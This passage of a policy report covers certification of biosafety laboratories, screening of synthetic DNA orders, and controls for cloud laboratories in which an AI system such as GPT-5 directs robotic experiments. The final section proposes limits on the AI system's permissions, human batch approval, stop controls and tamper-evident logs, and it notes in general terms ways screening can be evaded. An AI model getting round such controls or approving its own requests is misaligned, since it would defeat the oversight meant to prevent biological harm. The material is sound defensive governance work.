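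Sharing assessors would help countries that cannot support their own. Africa CDC's 45 assessors come from 21 states, which leaves 34 with none, and a country with one BSL-3 laboratory would struggle to keep even one assessor in practice. The poliovirus scheme was also short of assessors. There is a precedent for sharing in medical testing. In Accra in 2025, Africa CDC trained 23 people from ten countries to assess laboratories against ISO 15189, with World Bank support (Future Media News, 2025).

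A regional pool also faces problems with travel and language. Participants in Africa CDC's wider programme missed training because invitations came too late for them to get visas. Speakers of French, Portuguese and Arabic had less access to courses and documents. An assessor who cannot read Marlow's accident log will probably miss things, and a laboratory may lose points because it misunderstood a question, so the budget should include translation from the start.

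Some laboratories would still need building repairs. If rich countries want a certificate mainly to protect themselves from outbreaks, they should pay for a good part of the upgrades, and so should funders that make certification a condition of their grants. CEPI, an international organisation that finances vaccine development, is trying a version of this. Its pilot is helping 14 laboratories, five of them in Africa, adopt ISO 35001 over about 12 months, according to Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates* (2026). Supporting laboratories first is more promising than announcing a requirement and leaving them to find the money.

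Outside funding can also end. Africa CDC paid for the assessments, which spared laboratories a lot of bureaucracy, but donors support much of its programme. Masuku calls sustainability the largest unresolved challenge. The strategy for 2026–2030 puts more emphasis on national ownership and financing, and speakers at its launch urged African governments to invest more in their own systems.

An upgrade grant should therefore cover several years of power, parts and testing, with the government's share rising on a published schedule. If a donor pays only for construction, the laboratory may be unsafe to use three years later. If the maintenance money runs out, the assessors should narrow the certificate to the work Marlow can still do safely. That would be hard on Marlow's scientists, but the certificate would remain accurate and the hospital could still get its tuberculosis tests.

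## Does certification make organisations safer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether certification reduces accidents at high-containment laboratories. Studies of other workplaces suggest that outside checks can reduce injuries and pollution, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the best experiment, auditors hired by the factories they audited wrongly passed about 29% of pollution readings. Changing how auditors were hired, paid and checked cut these false passes by 80%.

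### What accident records can show

The United States publishes yearly figures for accidents with select agents, the organisms and toxins on its control list. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, a term that covers needle pricks, animal bites and spills outside a safety cabinet. None of these releases made anyone ill. The program counted 158 releases in 2020, one of which caused illness (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022).

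Registered organisations reported 66 releases in 2018, according to government figures published by the campaign group Judicial Watch, and 83 in 2024, although the number of registered organisations has generally been falling. This doesn't show that they became more dangerous, because they may have become more willing to report minor events. About half of the 83 reports concerned events with little or no risk of exposure.

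Comparing registered laboratories with unregistered ones is also difficult. Unregistered laboratories filed the other 190 reports in 2024, and they accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment. But these are mostly places such as hospital laboratories, where staff may handle a sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. Staff at registered laboratories usually know what they are handling, which could explain much of the difference.

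Canada's records are more useful because licensed laboratories must report incidents and the government publishes a rate. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people, or 67.5 incidents per 1,000 active licences. The previous year's report, *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023* (Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), lists 63 incidents affecting 85 people. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96.6% of the 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024 did not develop an infection, which leaves about 36 who did.

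Published accounts miss most of the laboratory infections that compulsory reporting catches. The 309 infections and escapes in the worldwide review cited by Garbuglia and colleagues amount to about 14 a year, while Canada alone recorded about four infections a year. Canada is unlikely to have more than a quarter of the world's laboratory infections, so most cases elsewhere probably never reach a journal. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) concluded that every existing list of such events is incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. The cause of a known infection often remains uncertain, as *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* points out, so it is often impossible to say whether a certifier could have prevented it.

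There seems to be no published study comparing laboratory accidents before and after ISO 35001 certification. Garbuglia and colleagues expect the standard's training requirements to reduce staff errors, but they give no figures showing a reduction. Africa CDC's evaluators also lacked such evidence.

Such a study would also be hard to interpret. Suppose Marlow has 20 accidents in the year before certification and staff report five of them. Certification brings better training and a simpler reporting form, and the next year Marlow has 12 accidents and staff report nine of them. Accidents have fallen by 40%, but reported accidents have risen by 80%.

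Infections are harder to overlook than spills, but they are too rare to show quickly whether certification improves safety. Canada's figures imply about four infections a year across roughly 1,050 licences. Suppose the government required certification for half of the licences, chosen at random, and this halved the infections under those licences. A standard statistical calculation suggests that it would take about 25 years to distinguish the improvement from chance. A halving of exposure incidents would be detectable in about a year and a half, but the number of recorded incidents depends on what staff choose to report, which certification is likely to change.

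### Safer organisations or organisations made safer

Certified laboratories could have fewer accidents than others because of selection, if careful laboratories are more likely to seek certificates. For example, suppose 50 careful laboratories have two accidents a year each and 50 careless ones have six each. If only the careful ones are certified, certified laboratories will have a third as many accidents as the others, even if certification changes nothing. Certification makes a laboratory safer only if the laboratory has fewer accidents than it would have had without the certificate.

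A funder choosing between two laboratories may not care whether certification made a laboratory safer or it was safer to begin with, because the certified one is probably safer either way. But if every laboratory in the world must have a certificate, having one no longer helps anyone choose. The scheme is then worth its cost only if it changes what laboratories do or stops those that cannot pass from doing dangerous work.

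Many studies cannot separate the effect of certification from differences in safety that existed beforehand. *Enhancing OSH Performance* examined data from 100 organisations and found fewer injuries and deaths at those certified to ISO 45001, the international standard for workplace safety. But the organisations chose whether to seek certification, and those that were already safer may have been more likely to do so.

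There is better evidence on OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied it in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* because it requires firms to adopt certain procedures but doesn't limit injuries. ISO 35001 takes a similar approach to laboratories. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It covered roughly 300 certified workplaces and, according to BSI, found that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%.

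BSI calls this conclusive proof, but it sells certification. Employers chose whether to apply. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the data, such as a firm's industry or its past injuries. It would be much harder to adjust for a new safety-minded manager who both applies for the certificate and replaces the old machines. Some of the 20% could therefore reflect which employers applied rather than the effect of certification.

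### Random inspections in California

Regulators often inspect workplaces where they already suspect a problem, so comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random, which largely avoids this bias. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

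Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or put firms out of business. The compensation figure is helpful because injured workers have a reason to claim, even if their employer would prefer not to report the injury.

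This is good evidence that a visit can change conduct. But the visitors were government inspectors with legal powers, so the result supports compulsory inspection more directly than private certification.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to requalify every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

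Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half of 473 plants, chosen at random, used the new arrangement for two years while the others kept the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
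| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them in unannounced visits |

A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors under the ordinary system could not have been taking all the measurements. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under that system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, with most readings just below it, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it.

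The new arrangement cut false passes by 80% across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme values reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

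Auditors under the new system reported more pollution than those under the old one, even though the plants they audited ended up emitting less. A regulator who saw only the audit reports might have concluded that the reform had failed, just as someone who only counted Marlow's accident reports might conclude that certification had made Marlow more dangerous.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped, but the researchers did not randomise when that change took effect.

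### Which findings could apply to laboratories

The lesson about auditors' incentives probably applies best to laboratories, because Marlow would normally choose and pay its own certification body. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, but Gujarat's auditors were also supposed to be supervised. In Gujarat the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Nobody has shown anything similar for laboratories, so the Gujarat result doesn't mean that 29% of laboratory certificates are false.

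Inspections might also reduce ordinary laboratory accidents. Incidents involving needles and other sharp objects were the most common kind in Canada's 2023 exposure figures, and they resemble injuries in other workplaces. An inspector can check whether staff have a safe place to dispose of used needles.

The studies do not show how much certification would reduce the risk of a pandemic, and it would be a mistake to apply the 9% or 20% reductions to it. Serious escapes are rare and may have different causes from everyday injuries. Marlow could halve its needle pricks and still have a damaged waste pipe like the one that released foot-and-mouth virus in Britain in 2007.

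Plants in Gujarat also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Marlow would have much less reason to fix what the auditors found if no government, funder or supplier took the certificate seriously.

### Choosing, paying and checking auditors

A worldwide scheme could take the choice of auditor away from Marlow. The international panel would draw names at random from a list of qualified auditors, and Marlow could object only to a conflict of interest. The list would be short for BSL-4 laboratories. A random draw would achieve little where one government office carries out all the audits, which is another reason for the panel to add a foreign specialist.

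Marlow would pay into a central fund, and the fund would pay the auditor the same fee whatever the verdict. The fee has to cover a thorough visit, because an auditor who loses money by testing every filter will be tempted to skip some.

A second team would then repeat part of the audit at one in five laboratories, chosen at random. If an auditor had falsified ten audits, the second team would have about an 89% chance of visiting at least one of those laboratories. The second team should concentrate on what it can measure or count, such as filter leaks or vials missing from the freezer, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether training is adequate. It should also visit soon after the first team, because after several months a different result might only mean that the filter had changed. In Gujarat the typical gap was ten days.

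Auditors could earn more when their results match the second team's. Paying them for each failing they found would reward them for inventing problems.

The second team should arrive unannounced, as it did in Gujarat. The experiment did not test the effect of surprise separately, but the reason for it is fairly obvious. American select-agent inspectors already make both announced and unannounced visits. Inspectors should be able to see Marlow's records, alarms and freezer inventory immediately. They may have to wait to enter the suite, because interrupting someone who is handling live bacteria could cause an accident.

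### When penalties and paperwork backfire

Strict certification could also lead staff to hide accidents, much as Marlow's director might hide a cracked seal from WHO. A technician who keeps quiet about a needle prick doesn't get preventive treatment, and Marlow can't learn from the accident.

The Gujarat experiment does not answer this objection. Penalties for inaccuracy could work there because someone else could measure the same chimney, but a needle prick may leave no evidence to check. A certifier should therefore be strict about what it can check independently and lenient about accidents that only staff can reveal. As with the cracked seal, prompt reporting should protect Marlow's certificate, and a cover-up should put it at risk.

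Incident data should include near misses, because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports that Canada's compulsory reporting system was notified of 928 events between 2016 and 2022, including 355 in which investigators confirmed that nobody had been exposed.

A confidential hotline would not be enough. The US health and agriculture departments let the public report concerns about select agents confidentially, but they have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. There may be little to report, or few people may know about the service or trust it. None of the experiments described here tested protected reporting, so its benefits are less certain than those of independent auditors.

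Certification can also lead managers to put their effort into records rather than judgement, because an auditor can check a signed training record more easily than a scientist's good sense. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience, so their files might well have satisfied an auditor. Experienced staff may do more of the risky work, but the cases are still a reason for auditors to watch people work and ask them to deal with a staged spill. Marlow should also be able to drop any form that nobody uses.

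The organisers of a worldwide scheme could not audit thousands of laboratories at once, so they could test its effect by choosing at random which to audit first and comparing those with the ones still waiting. Unannounced filter tests would be a better measure than accident reports. Researchers could also have staff practise with a harmless fluorescent liquid and count the mistakes. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments of this kind that found between one and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps (transfers of small amounts of liquid). Such errors are common enough to count within months, and the count does not depend on staff reporting their own mistakes.

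## Can DNA suppliers and automated laboratories be certified?

Certifiers could test a DNA supplier more directly than they could test almost any laboratory, because they can place a trial order and see whether the supplier fills it. No worldwide rule makes suppliers check their orders, and the main industry protocol depends largely on trust. The closest thing to certification is a policy the United States adopted on 5 November 2026, which will make federally funded scientists buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. There appears to be no comparable scheme for automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

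### Where a design becomes a molecule

A sequence on Marlow's computer is a text file, and it can't infect anyone or detect arsenic until someone makes the molecule. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into something that can multiply in a living system.

A check at this point works the same way whether a scientist, a chatbot or a biological design tool produced the sequence. It is also easier to enforce than a check on software. Marlow's staff may use a dozen design programs, including open-weight models that their developers can no longer control, but they probably buy DNA from only two or three companies. Those companies can hold a delivery until someone answers their questions.

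People can obtain a dangerous organism without synthesizing its DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointing out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. A supplier's certificate would also provide no information about the strains already in Marlow's freezer.

### One order from request to delivery

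Suppose Marlow's virology group follows its reviewers' advice and studies a harmless particle that carries the surface protein of the group's animal virus. The group orders the DNA for that protein from a supplier.

The supplier first checks the customer. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, describe three questions: whether the institution is legitimate, who the customer is, and whether the stated research is plausible. The supplier might phone Marlow's biosafety officer, using a number from the institute's website instead of the one on the order form. A laboratory certificate could help here if its scope included work with animal viruses, but it would not prove that the person placing the order worked at Marlow.

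Next, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It compares the DNA letters, then the protein they encode, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the order. It flags Marlow's order because the encoded protein resembles one from a related virus that infects people.

A biologist at the supplier now has to decide whether the match matters. Some matches are trivial, since dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. This one is more serious, so the biologist asks Marlow for a project description and its biosafety committee's approval. The documents show that the group wants only the surface protein, which cannot form a spreading virus by itself, so the supplier accepts the order.

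The supplier records the match, the questions, Marlow's answers and the reason for its decision. An auditor who later samples these records should concentrate on flagged orders that the supplier approved, because a careless reviewer would leave the most evidence there. Record-keeping should continue after delivery. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that customers who pass on a sequence of concern (one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) also verify the recipient and record the transfer.

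If the same order had come from an unknown company at a home address, and the buyer had refused to explain it, the supplier should have turned it down. But the buyer could then try elsewhere, so a refusal protects the public much better if the supplier also reports it to someone who can investigate or warn other suppliers.

Gammack, who works at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that doesn't screen may win the sale. This is why some suppliers have asked for regulation.

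### The industry protocol, the ISO standard and IBBIS

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2009 a group of suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which publishes a common screening protocol for its members.

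Two other efforts aim at suppliers in general. ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is an international standard for producing synthetic genes and controlling their quality. It also covers biosecurity screening. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, develops screening tools and standards.

| | What it asks of suppliers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
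| IGSC protocol | Compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens, check customers, keep records, and refuse or report suspicious orders | Mostly the members themselves |
| ISO 20688-2 | Meet requirements for production and quality, and screen orders and customers | A certification body, if the supplier hires one |
| IBBIS | Nothing compulsory; it offers free screening software and helps to develop standards | Nobody, because IBBIS sets no duty to audit |

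Gammack calls the IGSC arrangement "largely an honor system", in which companies agreed how to behave and asked one another to comply. Kato and colleagues consider the IGSC's standards among the most detailed available to suppliers, but those standards apply only to members. ISO 20688-2 could support an independent certificate, although there seems to be no public register of suppliers that hold one. A supplier could also pass most of an audit against the standard by making accurate DNA, even though accuracy has no bearing on whether a customer should receive the DNA.

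There is some evidence that voluntary screening leaves gaps. ARI, an American advocacy group that campaigns for compulsory screening, describes tests in which several US companies were willing to ship fragments of select-agent viruses to home addresses without asking questions (ARI, 2026). Tests of this kind show that some suppliers fail but don't show how many. They also show that an outsider can check how a supplier behaves without its cooperation.

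### The American policy of November 2026

The US government's previous framework, from 2024, asked suppliers to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA or RNA. Suppliers could choose their own software, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. From 13 October 2026, suppliers would also have to recognise sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences did not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before that deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

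On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. They require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

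To qualify, a supplier must pass every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a "screener" that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that identify sequences of concern, and test both screeners and suppliers with mock attempts to get past them. The screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

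A researcher who violates the policy can immediately lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. If Marlow were an American institute with federal grants, its director would have a strong reason to stop scientists from ordering DNA on their own credit cards.

But if Marlow were funded entirely by private donations, the policy would not apply to it, and it could buy from any supplier. NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted by 王, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified practice but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

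In the same report, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that because the policy covers only sequences of at least 50 nucleotides, someone could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. A lower threshold would catch more of these orders, but very short sequences also occur in many harmless organisms, so reviewers would spend more time on false alarms. Suppliers could instead compare orders with one another, but they are reluctant to do so openly because an order can reveal a customer's unpublished research.

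### The bills before Congress

U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January 2026. Under the bill, DNA suppliers would send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect pieces of one sequence spread across orders to different companies. The system would be designed to protect customers' privacy.

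The bill would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA to buyers in the United States, whoever pays for the research. It would also cover firms that make or resell synthesis machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

The bill's "conformity assessment system" is close to what this field normally calls certification. Auditors would examine how suppliers had handled orders and customers, and testers would place deceptive orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to correct the problem and could then lose its status. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. The bill does not specify whether government staff or independent bodies would do the audits. Audits by the department might not be third-party certification,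 but suppliers would probably take them more seriously.

The bill has two provisions meant to limit the burden on ordinary research. Suppliers could offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and clearly harmless sequences would be exempt from customer checks. These are sensible concessions, though a new company or a small foreign institute would take longer to qualify for faster reviews.

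Neither this bill nor its House counterpart has become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that members introduced the House bill on 31 August and sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Unless Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse when its current term ends in January 2027. NTI is already urging the sponsors to combine the two and pass the result early in the next Congress.

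*The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, from the House Science Committee, also describes a less strict option for Congress, a bill that would support voluntary standards "without regulation". Certifiers could audit against these standards, but the companies that skip screening now could ignore them. An *Open Letter* (2026) in GEN, whose signatories include life scientists and former White House officials, called in June for compulsory screening and record keeping. Suppliers also dislike the idea of separate state laws. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements, and Gammack warns that people could easily get around rules that differ from state to state.

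### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. Its biosecurity provisions would legally require suppliers of certain biotechnology products to check orders and confirm that customers have a legitimate need. These products include synthetic DNA that could contribute to a dangerous organism, and machines that make synthetic DNA. National authorities would enforce the rules, but the European Parliament and member governments must agree on the text before it binds suppliers. In July 2026, Kato and colleagues found that the European Union still had no fully harmonised screening duty.

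The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. A British supplier that ignores it breaks no rule specific to DNA synthesis. Kato and colleagues describe the country's approach to synthesis as still evolving within a broader biological security strategy.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, provides for a control list of important equipment and special biological agents. Buyers must register listed items so that the authorities can trace them, and individuals may not buy or own listed items. The law's effect on DNA synthesis depends on what the list contains, and the law does not specify how suppliers should screen sequences. Kato and colleagues conclude that published screening rules across Asia remain inconsistent.

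In the near future, American rules may have more influence abroad than any treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that conditions for access to the US market could spread screening worldwide by giving suppliers a commercial incentive. A supplier in Shanghai or Berlin that wants orders from American universities would need to meet those conditions, and might find it simpler to screen all its customers than to run two systems. This incentive would not apply to suppliers with no American customers.

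### Certifying the software and certifying the supplier

Certifying software and certifying a supplier would require different assessments. An evaluator tests software by running it on a common set of sequences that experts have already sorted into dangerous and harmless, so buyers can compare products. To assess a supplier, someone has to find out what its staff do when the software flags a sequence.

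A supplier whose screening software earns a better certificate may still stop fewer dangerous orders. Suppose product A flags 97 of 100 dangerous sequences in a test and product B flags 90. If a supplier using product A has overworked staff who approve one in five flagged orders without asking any questions, it would stop only about 78 of the 100. A supplier that uses product B and investigates every flag properly could stop 90.

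The test set should also include harmless sequences. Software that flagged every order would catch all the dangerous ones, but it would give reviewers too many false alarms and delay harmless orders, such as the DNA for Marlow's glowing bacteria, for weeks.

Evaluators also have to decide how much of the test set to publish. If developers can see all of it, they may tune their products to those sequences and do worse on others. NIST could publish some examples and keep the rest secret, replacing them regularly.

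Testing a DNA supplier reliably takes many test orders. A supplier that misses one dangerous order in ten has about a 35% chance of catching all the dangerous orders in a test of ten, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Testers would also need to vary the customers and delivery addresses, because a supplier may screen unknown customers strictly but accept any order from a university without checking it.

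Both kinds of certificate can go out of date. A study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned sequences escaped existing screening software and that updates improved detection (described in general terms in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). A certificate should therefore specify the software version, set a deadline for installing security updates, and lapse if the supplier misses it. Updates also need funding, which is harder to arrange for free software than for a commercial product.

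Newer methods may help, for example by comparing predicted protein shapes or recognising patterns that related proteins share. Kato and colleagues caution that few suppliers use these methods routinely and that they need further validation. A certifier should require a minimum level of performance on the test set and let developers choose the method.

### Targets and public lists

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and with little friction.

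Meeting both numerical targets would be a large improvement, but buyers could still evade screening. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% of all companies would screen effectively. Someone who tried five companies at random would have about an 81% chance of reaching at least one that did not. Reporting refusals would reduce this chance, since the first company to turn the buyer down could alert the authorities.

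Monrad and colleagues also want "strategic ambiguity", so that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts with certification, because customers need to know which suppliers are certified, and a public list would also reveal which are not. A scheme could keep test scores and the reasons for a suspension confidential, but the list would still identify uncertified suppliers. The conflict mostly disappears if the law bans uncertified suppliers from selling, which is another argument for covering the whole market.

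### Benchtop machines and suppliers outside the schemes

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. If Marlow bought one, no supplier would see its orders, so the checks would have to be built into the machine or done before the sale.

NTI explains that the 2024 American framework already covered the sale of DNA synthesisers, and that the new policy also requires each machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The machine may work offline only within limits that NIST has verified. A product certificate would suit these requirements well. An evaluator could try to make a test sequence on the machine, try again with it disconnected from the internet, and then attempt to install altered software.

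The certificate would need to cover the machine for as long as it is in use. Marlow might sell it to another laboratory after five years, when the maker no longer updates the software. The maker could require new owners to register and could refuse to sell supplies for machines that had missed an update. These rules would anger some honest owners, so when the maker sells a machine, it should commit to supporting it for a set period.

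Machines already in use are a harder problem because the policy covers only newly sold ones, and Gronvall worries about how many are in laboratories today. The government encourages makers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require them to. National authorities could start by asking laboratories to declare their synthesisers, and an auditor visiting Marlow for its biosafety certificate could check the serial numbers. However, an owner who had bought a machine for misuse would presumably not declare it.

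Cost may also keep suppliers outside the schemes. A small company in a country with no screening law may not be able to afford commercial software or a biologist to review flagged orders. Kato and colleagues propose shared screening systems, training and technical help alongside any common baseline. The free software from IBBIS would lower software costs. A regional team of reviewers could lower staff costs by handling difficult orders for several companies, much as regional assessors in Africa serve laboratories. Masisi and colleagues suggest that the African Union and Africa CDC agree common expectations for screening across member states, which would give such a team one set of rules to apply.

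Customers in poorer countries also need protection from unjustified refusals. A supplier in California may not recognise a new institute in Kampala, and when in doubt, the easiest course is to refuse the order. A certifier could check refused orders for signs of this and require suppliers to accept other evidence that a customer is legitimate, such as confirmation from a national biosafety authority.

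### An AI system in a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory uses robots to run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. The customer may receive only data and never handle the material. Cloud laboratories have one advantage over DNA synthesis for a certifier, which is that the operator can see the whole experiment, whereas a DNA supplier cannot see what a customer does after delivery.

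In one well-documented system, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. They used it to work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with cellular machinery but without living cells. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, robots can run thousands of these reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, so the price of the ingredients becomes the limit.

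GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of the ingredients for a gram of a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the project's own paper, describes this as a 40% reduction from the previous best result, with 27% more protein per litre.

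The paper credits the automated system with designing and running the experiments, analysing the data and generating new hypotheses. People chose the goal, built the laboratory and were still needed to keep it running. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, argues that the AI model was not solely responsible for the gains. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* likewise describes the results as measurable but the limitations as significant. The project shows that a language model can direct a long series of narrow, repetitive experiments. It provides much less evidence about work with living microbes, which can grow, mutate or contaminate other samples.

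Software checked that GPT-5 had specified each experiment properly before the robots ran it. Such a check can reject an instruction that omits a volume or calls for an ingredient the laboratory does not stock, but a dangerous experiment could pass if its instructions were complete. An operator that took on riskier work would need a separate check for hazards.

### What an operator's certificate could require

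Masisi and colleagues report growing interest in governing cloud laboratories, but they find that much of the discussion is conceptual and that there are no internationally agreed standards. A first standard could borrow from DNA screening and from the rules for ordinary laboratories.

Suppose Marlow hires a cloud laboratory to improve its arsenic-sensing bacteria and lets an AI system choose the experiments. The laboratory's operator should check Marlow as a DNA supplier would and identify a person at Marlow who is responsible for the AI system's instructions. Otherwise the operator might verify the account without learning who, if anyone, is supervising the AI system. If the experiments need new DNA, the operator should buy it from a certified supplier or screen the sequence itself.

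Automated laboratories work too quickly for a person to review every experiment carefully. Spending one minute reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures in the GPT-5 project would have taken 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and the reviewer's attention would have lapsed. It would be better for a biologist to approve limits for a whole batch, such as the permitted organisms, genes and ingredients and the maximum volumes. The robots could then run any experiment within those limits. If an instruction called for a new gene, a different organism or a much larger culture, they would stop until a qualified person approved the change.

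The approver should work for the operator, not the customer, and should see the project's purpose as well as its next step. Small changes can each look harmless but together move the project towards something Marlow never declared.

The operator should also limit the AI system's account. The system may need to propose experiments and read results, but it does not need to buy DNA, change the hazard checks, create accounts or approve its own requests. A separate control should let staff stop the robots even if the AI system or its connection fails. Auditors can test the account's limits by logging in with its permissions and trying each forbidden action. This would assess the safeguards around the model, regardless of what evaluations of the model had found.

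Finally, the operator needs records that nobody can change without detection. One method attaches a short code to each log entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes an instruction from March, the codes from that entry onward no longer match. The operator could still recalculate all the codes to hide a change, so it should send the latest one to an outside body each day. The outside body would not see Marlow's data, but an auditor could later use the code to confirm that the entries up to that point had not changed since it was sent.

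These records would show that nobody had altered an entry after the deposit, but the entry could still have been false when the computer wrote it. For example, a technician could have loaded the wrong bacterium into a correctly labelled tube. Auditors should therefore compare the log with deliveries, waste and samples from the machines, as they would when checking declared work in any other laboratory.

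An operator's certificate would not cover laboratories that run their own robots. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using scripts written by an OpenAI model. If Marlow installed its own robot and connected it to an AI system, no outside operator would check the customer or approve a batch. Marlow's biosafety certificate would have to cover those tasks, and the audit team would need someone who could read the robot's permissions as well as its maintenance log.

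## What could testing show about a biological AI system?

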